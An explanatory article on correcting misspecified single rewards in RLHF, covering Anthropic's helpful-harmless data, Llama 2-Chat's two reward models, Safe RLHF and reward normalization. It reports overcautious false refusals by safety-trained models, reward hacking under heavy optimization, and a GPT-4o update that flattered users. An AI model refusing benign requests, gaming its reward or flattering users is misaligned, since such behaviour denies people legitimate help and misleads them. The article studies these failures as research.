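# Using Several Reward Models to Correct a Misspecified Single Reward in RLHF

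## What a single reward model leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which response they will pick, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write the goal down as a formula, as is usually the case with qualities like helpfulness or tact. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

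Standard RLHF uses one reward model, the network that scores responses. Its single score has to reflect several criteria and the preferences of everyone whose comparisons went into the data. Single-reward misspecification is the error that comes from merging either the criteria or people's differing preferences into one reward function. Some methods use several rewards instead. Meta's Llama 2-Chat combines two reward models with a rule, Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness under a limit on a separately learned measure of harm, and rewarded soups trains one model per reward and combines the models afterwards. Whether these methods are worth the added complexity depends on how much a single score leaves out.

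### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF trains a language model, called the policy, that can already produce text and, usually, follow instructions. The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.

The second step fits the reward model, r, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The usual choice here is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B equal to the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

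P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2.94 gives 95%. For each comparison in the data, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. Only the difference matters. Add the same constant to both rewards and nothing changes, so a Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero. A score of 1.3 carries no information, on its own, about whether a response is any good.

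In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

average of r(response) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β controls how strongly training penalizes that movement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to only 0.001 and suspected that they could have omitted the penalty.

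The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what its designers wanted to measure. Under enough optimization, the policy drifts toward responses that score well but do worse on the intended measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model, which they call a preference model, on each half. They then optimized a policy against one preference model and used the other as a check. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used for optimization gave the policy higher rewards than the held-out one did.

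Reward hacking would happen even with a single judge and a single criterion, since any learned score has errors to exploit. Misspecification is a separate problem with what the reward represents, and it would remain even if the network fitted its data perfectly. Adding reward models might therefore fix the misspecification without reducing the hacking.

### The case against one reward function

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the known weaknesses of RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that the standard way of fitting a reward model to human values is "doubly-misspecified" because it goes wrong both for one person and for a population.

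What one person wants from an answer depends on context that the reward model never sees, because it scores only the text. That person's preferences also change over time. It may even be a mistake to assume that they fit any reward function. Casper and colleagues cite several papers in their survey that argue this, but they count the problem as a marginal case among the fundamental limits of RLHF, because better models of human judgment can help in practice.

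The problem with a population is more structural, because the textbook formulation of RLHF contains only one human, with one reward function, plus random noise. If two annotators disagree, the formulation treats the disagreement as noise. It cannot distinguish real differences of opinion from lapses of attention, so the majority's preferences prevail over those of groups with few annotators in the pool. As recently as 2026, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis) described both RLHF and direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, as often assuming that annotators share the same preferences.

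Casper and colleagues cite three earlier projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. These rates are not high, since coin flips would agree 50% of the time, but they alone don't show how much of the disagreement is principled and how much comes from carelessness or loose instructions. The 63% comes from Bai and colleagues, who let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not filter them by label quality. On the same sample of about 320 comparisons, their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if pooling many judges cancels much of their error. Treating disagreement as noise is therefore partly right, which is presumably why it works as well as it does.

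### What happens when the judges are pooled

The part that is not noise can do strange things. Suppose a request sits on the border of what an assistant ought to answer, and annotators compare a full answer with a refusal. Those who judge helpfulness prefer the full answer 95% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels alone would learn a margin of +2.94 in its favor. Those who judge harmlessness prefer the refusal 95% of the time, for a margin of −2.94. Now pool the labels, 60% from judges of helpfulness and 40% from judges of harmlessness. The full answer wins

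0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry margin that fits a 59% win rate is ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about +0.36.

Both groups have strong opinions, but the reward model ends up with a faint preference for answering that neither group holds. A single, nearly indifferent judge who picked the full answer 59 times in 100 would produce identical data. The margin's sign and size also depend on the mix of judges, even when the request and the two responses stay the same. With the proportions reversed the margin is −0.36, with an even split it is zero, and with 80% judges of helpfulness it is about +1.21.

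With more than two responses to rank, the arithmetic gets less intuitive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooled comparisons converge to. (Two of the three also signed the survey by Casper and colleagues, so the two works are not independent.) They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but never reaches the reward model, such as the identity of the annotator or the criterion the annotator was applying. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data, with unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, ranks responses by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses in the set:

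Borda count of A = average, over all responses B, of P(A over B)

The Borda count measures how often people prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it. In one illustration, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For the minority who need the grant, the information matters enormously. Mentioning it gives the greater average benefit across all users, but a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons learns to favor leaving it out.

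A synthetic test in the same paper makes the gap easy to compute. Items run from 0 to 1, and an item's value is its own number, except that every item from 0.8 upward is worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average value still rises across the whole range, but the Borda count climbs to about 0.9 just below the 0.8 mark and then falls by half, so that even the item at 1 reaches only 0.55. The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on comparisons of these items closely followed the Borda count rather than the average.

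Their theory also shows that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context shifts the value of every response by independent random amounts from the same distribution, and that distribution is not too odd. Treating disagreement as noise therefore does little damage when it behaves like noise. The damage comes when the same people, or the same criterion, consistently favor or penalize certain responses. More labels of the same sort will not help then, because they proved that no deterministic method can always recover the average ranking from pooled comparisons, however many it gets. They also point out that Borda voting gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, since exaggerating them can change the result.

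### The proposal, and where it stops

Casper and colleagues suggested multi-objective oversight as a remedy, in which the training signal rates each output on several objectives instead of one. They wrote that this could make oversight more flexible and help developers steer toward a chosen balance between competing values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They also mentioned constraints, and reward models that allow for several underlying reward functions, as ways to keep minority preferences from being treated as noise.

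The survey says little else about using several reward models. That paragraph contains no algorithm or experiment, and it does not describe later systems that resemble its proposal, such as Safe RLHF, which appeared in October 2023, after the survey. The survey cites the rewarded soups paper by Ramé and colleagues under a different heading, on tracking uncertainty in the learned reward, as evidence that an ensemble of rewards can make a model's text more diverse. It mentions Llama 2-Chat as an example of a model trained with RLHF.

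The simplest way to use several rewards is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined margin in the borderline request is 0.6 × 2.94 − 0.4 × 2.94, or about +0.59, so the full answer still wins. The main benefit is that the developer now chooses the weights and can revise them without hiring new annotators, whereas in the pooled model they were a by-product of the labeling budget. But because the weighted sum is still a single number, enough helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm.

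No arrangement of reward models can make people agree. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues call it trivial that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and they class this as a limit of AI alignment in general, not just of RLHF. Elsewhere they draw a comparison to democracies, which also fail to satisfy everyone but tend to be more acceptable than the alternatives. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) takes a similar approach to groups, treating their conflicting preferences as separate objectives and looking for policies that cannot improve for one group without getting worse for another. Many policies can meet that condition, so somebody still has to choose among them.

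### Two datasets, one preference model

A year before the survey proposed multi-objective oversight, Bai and colleagues partly implemented it when training Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately but trained a single preference model on both. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to get it to produce toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

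One experiment showed the conflict between the criteria clearly. The team trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on a fixed total of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would score near 50%, so a score far below that means the model ranks responses backwards. This makes sense because the response that complies most fully with an attack is the most "helpful" one.

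Training preference models on both kinds of data mostly solved the problem. The models did well on both, and the exact mix mattered less as they got larger. The team also tried weighting the harmlessness loss up to ten times as heavily as the helpfulness loss. This weights losses while fitting one model, which is different from taking a weighted sum of rewards. Going from equal to tenfold weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, their preference model scored 86%, compared with a mean human score of 75%.

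The same experiment can show a sharp conflict and also suggest that one model is enough because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels mostly came from different prompts. In the borderline example, both groups judged the same request, whereas in Anthropic's data, helpfulness labels came from ordinary tasks and harmlessness labels from attacks. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so a single function can favor full answers to the ordinary tasks and refusals to the attacks without contradicting itself. Bai and colleagues guessed that their mixed models did roughly this, first classifying the request and then scoring the response accordingly, and that larger models were better at the classification. The below-chance scores are therefore good evidence that neither criterion can substitute for the other, but poor evidence that each needs its own network.

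The trained policies still struck the wrong balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Early in the project, many gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. On attack prompts, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the range covered by the preference data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise. The team attributed this to over-optimizing harmlessness and under-optimizing helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on attack prompts. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response each time, the data contained little about how to reply well to a harmful request, for example by explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it.

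Their remedy was to train the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which they said "partially resolved" the issue. This did not require a second reward model, but it shows that the proportions of prompts and comparisons had been setting the trade-off between the two criteria. Across all three rounds of collection, Anthropic gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, but did not argue that helpfulness deserves nearly three times the weight.

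Siththaranjan and colleagues returned to Anthropic's data to see what was lost by pooling it. They trained separate reward models on the helpfulness half, the harmlessness half and both halves together. They then measured each model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons and how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into harmful output.

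| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness-only model scores at chance on helpfulness here, whereas Bai and colleagues found scores well below chance, so the strength of the opposition between the two objectives seems to vary with the setup. On jailbreaks, training on the harmlessness data alone brought the error rate under 4%, and adding the helpfulness data raised it to 25%. Sorting by prompt fails on jailbreaks because they disguise a harmful request as an ordinary task. These are error rates for reward models, and the study did not train a policy on each one to see what it would output. The finding that larger models handle the mixture better also suggests that some of the 25% error would disappear with scale.

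Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a repair that keeps a single model. It predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and the range is wider where the labels conflict. Judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the jailbreak error to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. They note that training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and then combining them would be a more direct fix, but it requires knowing which criterion each annotator was applying. Anthropic knew because it had collected the two sets of data separately. When annotators interpret the same instructions differently, there is no record of who applied which criterion, so the data can't be split this way.

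## Llama 2-Chat: two reward models joined by a rule

When Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its Llama 2 language models, it collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, so it knew which criterion its annotators were applying. It trained a reward model for each criterion and combined the two with an if-then rule. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLAMA 2* that they used two models because Bai and colleagues had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which could make it hard for one reward model to do well on both.

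### Separate labels, overlapping data

For both criteria, annotators wrote a prompt, compared two responses from different versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behavior and chose the safer response under a set of guidelines. Under these guidelines, a good reply deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks, and then offers further information if possible. Anthropic's harmlessness data had mostly lacked such a description of a good reply.

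Safety annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of the safety comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response.

A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so a cutoff on it means little without an outside reference, which the safe and unsafe labels provide. Touvron and colleagues added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. The term raised the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

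Both reward models trained on a mix of safety and helpfulness comparisons. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and from Anthropic's harmlessness set, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons helped most on pairs where both responses were safe, which makes sense because safety gives little reason to choose between them. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, mixed with equal parts of data from Meta's safety set and from open-source collections.

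Touvron and colleagues then measured how often each model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons:

| Model | Safety test, all pairs | Safety test, "significantly better" | Helpfulness test, all pairs | Helpfulness test, "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

Each reward model is more accurate on its own test, but the safety model trails by 7 points on helpfulness and the helpfulness model by only 1.7 points on safety. The helpfulness model was trained on plenty of safety data, so it is close to the single mixed model that Meta wanted to avoid, and it was nearly as accurate on safety as the safety model. Touvron and colleagues did not report results for a single model trained on all the data, so we can't tell from these accuracies whether using two models is better.

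### The rule, step by step

The rule takes both scores, each between 0 and 1, and keeps one of them:

- If Meta has tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe response, use the safety score.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score whatever the prompt.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

The logit function, ln(s / (1 − s)), then converts the chosen score s from the 0-to-1 scale back to an unlimited one, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 2.94. Next, whitening shifts and rescales the rewards to a standard average and spread, which Touvron and colleagues found important for stable training and for keeping the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

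The Llama 2 paper also shows both models' scores for some sample responses, so readers can apply the rule by hand. One response explains how Ponzi schemes work and are set up, another refuses to help a car dealer cheat customers, and the last offers insulting jokes for a comedy roast. The table gives each reward after the logit and before whitening, with and without a tag on the prompt.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
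|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi explanation | 0.21 | 0.98 | −1.32 | +3.89 |
| Refusal to help cheat customers | 0.95 | 0.20 | +2.94 | −1.39 |
| Insulting jokes | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 |

The jokes get −2.94 with or without the tag. A higher helpfulness score would not change that, though it would raise a weighted sum. The scores of the other two responses depend almost entirely on the tag.

On tagged prompts, the rule uses only the safety score. Two other variants of the model, trained on more safety data, answered the same roast request. One declined to write hurtful jokes but offered gentle ones, scoring 0.91 for safety and 0.48 for helpfulness. The other declined and offered none, scoring 0.94 and 0.41. If the prompt is tagged, the rule gives the reply without jokes the higher reward.

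The reward also jumps at the safety threshold of 0.15. For an untagged prompt and a response with a helpfulness score of 0.98, the reward is −1.73 just below the threshold and +3.89 at it. Raising the safety score further doesn't change the reward. For a very unhelpful response, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, the reward drops from −1.73 to −2.94 at the threshold, even though the response is safer.

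The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe (precision), but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). The helpfulness model alone would set the reward for the other 45% if their prompts had no tag. The tags are a second safeguard, but a jailbreak can get past them too. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, since the safety model scored 90.4% of them below 0.5, but it would presumably flag more safe ones as well.

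It is hard to say how much the rule shaped the finished model's behavior, because Touvron and colleagues defined it for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and added PPO only after the fourth of five rounds. Until then they had used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses and trains on the one with the highest reward. To check for reward hacking, they compared their rewards with those of a more general reward model trained on open-source data. They saw no divergence and suspected that repeated updates to the models had helped.

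### More safety data, more false refusals

Touvron and colleagues also tested how the amount of safety data affects the policy. They trained six variants with the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and varied the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. They scored the variants with their own two reward models. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the very low scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed flat, which they attributed to already having enough helpfulness data.

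Although the average stayed flat, false refusals increased. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, they rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one case to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, which the team picked because they sound dangerous but are not, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. For example, the model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack" because it mistook the sweet for a drug.

In another case, someone asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The variant trained without safety data wrongly described it as a spicy Thai dish, scoring 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The variant trained on all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan, scoring 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If this prompt had been tagged, which is plausible given its wording, the rule would have given the warning a higher reward than the attempted answer.

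### Does splitting make the job easier?

Touvron and colleagues argued that using two reward models "eases the reward modeling task" because a single model has to judge responses and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared separate and combined reward models, a comparison Meta did not report, though they used far smaller models. They trained six language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both. They used three random seeds for each combination and tested the resulting 54 reward models on three public benchmarks.

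Their results on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated refusals, are the most useful for judging Meta's argument. XSTest includes both prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that only sound as if it should.

| Training data | Correct when the right reply is a refusal | Correct when the right reply is an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
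| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

On each kind of prompt, the mixed model does worse than the specialist for that kind but far better than the other specialist. Each specialist barely distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The harmlessness model scores refusals higher almost everywhere, and the helpfulness model scores answers higher. Splitting the reward model makes each model's job easier only because something else decides which one to consult. In Llama 2-Chat that is mostly the prompt tag, so whoever or whatever assigns the tags has to tell dangerous requests from innocent ones.

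Tanwar and Atanasova use a retention score to summarize how much accuracy is lost by mixing. The score is the share of comparisons the mixed model got right, among those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was 0.96 on one set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons but 0.24 on a set of adversarial ones, which penalize responses that only look helpful. These averages make mixing look worse than it is, because when two specialists disagree about a pair of responses, one of them must be right. Together they get credit for every such comparison, though no real system could reliably get these right without knowing which specialist to trust.

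They also looked for the cause inside the networks. For each specialist, they identified the neurons most active on its own type of data and found that the two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons that belonged to only one set lowered accuracy by at most slightly more than a point.

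In a further test, they copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, which is decent evidence that the two objectives compete for the same parts of the network. The evidence is much weaker on helpfulness tasks, where the average was only −0.04.

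Model size limits how far these findings apply to Llama 2-Chat. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, the smallest SmolLM2 model, with 135 million parameters, scored about 6 points lower when trained on mixed data than the average of its two specialists. The gap was about 4 points at 360 million parameters and about 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, but the largest of them has under a billion parameters, and its results with mixed data varied a lot between seeds. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models handle mixed data better. Llama 2-Chat goes up to 70 billion parameters, where the penalty for mixing could be very small.

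### Several attributes in one network

Sharing neurons between criteria is not always a problem. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, for a different set of criteria, training one network on all of them improved it. Their reward model has one body and two outputs. The first gives an overall score and learns from ordinary comparisons. The second learns to predict ratings of separate attributes, such as coherence and verbosity.

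They tested their joint model for reward hacking by using it to optimize a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts unlike those in its training data. In place of human judgment, they used a larger reward model trained on a broad collection of human preferences. The larger model's scores kept rising as optimization continued. The benefit remained when they ignored the joint model's attribute ratings and scored responses with only its overall score, so it seems to come from what the shared body learns.

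Training the two parts as separate networks and combining their scores was less reliable. The separate pair still worked under PPO, but it did worse than an ordinary single reward model when used to pick the best of up to 405 responses from the policy. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the attribute model, which had much less training data and weakened the combined score. Adding a poor reward model can therefore make reward hacking worse.

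These results conflict less with Tanwar and Atanasova's than they appear to. In their theory, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attribute ratings, taken together, rise with the overall preference, which is reasonable for coherence or correctness. But helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a risky request, so the two objectives can compete within a shared network.

### What later systems did

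Meta returned to a single reward model for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this model as "covering different capabilities" and trained much as Llama 2's were. Meta used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses for the next round of training, then applied direct preference optimization, which it had found took less compute than PPO and worked better. The paper's account of reward modeling gives no reason for dropping the second model, so the change is weak evidence that the split had failed. Llama 2's if-then rule was designed for PPO, so it had no obvious place in the new process.

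*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also evaluates the reasoning before it. Each general query belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and the matching model supplies its preference reward. This works like Llama 2's prompt tag but omits the 0.15 safety threshold, so an unsafe answer to a query from the helpfulness dataset gets no safety score.

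Having two reward models did not protect DeepSeek from reward hacking either. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer exposure to them could lead to hacking. For mathematics and code, it checked answers with fixed rules instead of learned reward models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Adding a new term to a sum of rewards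 can do this even if the weights on the existing terms stay the same.

The new reward is only one possible cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually but that they might have contributed in combination. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it because of good results in trials with users. Those trials were a poor safeguard here because, much like the new reward, they measured whether users liked the responses.

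### Normalizing each reward before adding

Even with sensible weights, a sum can favor one reward because of its scale. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 8 and 0. With equal weights, the second has the higher total, 8 to 3, but only because the helpfulness scores are more spread out. The same problem occurs in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a developer adds the rewards before normalizing, the reward that varies most can dominate the total. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, gives this as a reason to normalize each reward separately.

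The method it uses comes from *GDPO* (2026), which also identifies that normalizing the sum of several rewards loses information. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the better response earns one reward and the other earns none, the totals are 1 and 0. If the better response earns both, the totals are 2 and 0. Normalizing the totals gives +0.71 and −0.71 in both cases, so the policy gets no stronger signal for satisfying two criteria than for satisfying one. *GDPO* instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which still gives ±0.71 in the first case but gives ±1.41 in the second. It then rescales these sums across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

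Llama 2's whitening does not normalize the two scores separately, because it comes after the rule has chosen between them. But separate normalization can make a small difference in scores as large as a big one. In a group of two, responses with safety scores of 0.95 and 0.94 end up as far apart as responses with scores of 0.95 and 0.05. The developer also still has to choose the weights, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on harm during training.

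## Safe RLHF: maximizing helpfulness under a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) makes the policy as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. Developers set this limit instead of choosing a weight on harm.

### Two rankings and a safety label

Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

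Both rankings cover the same responses and can conflict on a single prompt. One model therefore could not fit both by recognizing the type of prompt, although this approach could work with Anthropic's data.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers agreed with the annotators at least 90% of the time on the separate questions, but less than 80% of the time on overall preferences. Some of the disagreement among annotators was evidently about how to weigh the two criteria, but most of it remained with separate questions, where they still disagreed on about a third of comparisons.

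### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. For a pair in which annotators ranked response A as more harmful than response B, its loss is

loss = −log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A × C(A)) − log σ(s_B × C(B))

where s is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two grow when a safe response has a positive cost or an unsafe one has a negative cost.

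If both responses are safe, the comparison term is the same for costs of 4 and 2 as for costs of −2 and −4, but the label terms favor the negative pair. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response exactly on the safety boundary, with a cost of zero. On this interpretation, a cost of +2.94 means a 95% probability that the response is unsafe.

On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training correctly ranked 74% to 76% of pairs and correctly classified 85% to 96% of responses as safe or unsafe. Training on rankings as well as labels helped, since harmlessness improved much less when the team used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

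### The limit and the multiplier

The goal that Dai and colleagues first wrote down was to maximize the average reward while keeping C at or below zero for every response. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they relaxed it to a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The margin d was 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower.

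A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns this limit into a penalty. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy trains to maximize (R − λC) / (1 + λ), and λ changes as training goes on:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost + d)

In the first round, λ started at 1 and its step size, α, was 0.01. An average cost of 5 would raise ln(λ) from 0 to 0.05, so λ would become 1.051 and harm would get slightly more weight. An average cost of −5 would lower λ to 0.951. The policy always trains on a weighted sum, but the weight on harm rises until the policy meets the limit and falls once the policy is safer than required.

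### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers about half the time. In each round, they collected responses from the latest policy, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round on, the team also attacked the latest model and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses.

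According to the annotators, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, the model's Elo rating rose by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

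Both criteria improved substantially, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the multiplier, because the prompts, the preference data, both learned models, the cost limit and the multiplier's step size all changed between rounds. The team did not report a three-round run with the same data and a fixed weight.

### Would a fixed weight have worked as well?

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights in a smaller experiment. They trained policies on R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF.

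In theory, the right fixed weight should work as well as one that changes during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of the Safe RLHF problem in which the policy can be any distribution over responses. The best policy under the limit is then also the best policy for R − λC at one particular value of λ. Real training differs from this ideal, and a changing weight may lead to a better policy. But the seven fixed weights tested were widely spaced and could also have missed the best one. The comparison is stronger evidence that Safe RLHF saves developers from searching for a good weight than that no fixed weight could match it.

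The use of GPT-4 as a judge adds some doubt. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate responses from many methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, while the scores from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models correlated at only 0.13. A judge whose ratings mostly reflect one overall quality is poorly suited to measuring a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 may be better at this than the smaller model, and its Elo ratings broadly agreed with people's.

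### Safe on average

The most serious weakness of Safe RLHF is that it replaces a limit on the cost of every response with a limit on the average cost. Suppose three responses have costs of −3, −3 and +5. Their average is −0.33, which passes the first round's limit of zero even though one of the three is harmful. They would fail the later limit of −3, but responses with costs of −10, −10 and +5 would pass it. Llama 2's safety threshold, by contrast, applied to each response separately.

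A policy trained under a limit on average cost can lower that average by fixing harmful responses or by making safe ones even more cautious, so it may end up too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. One of the paper's tests started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer.

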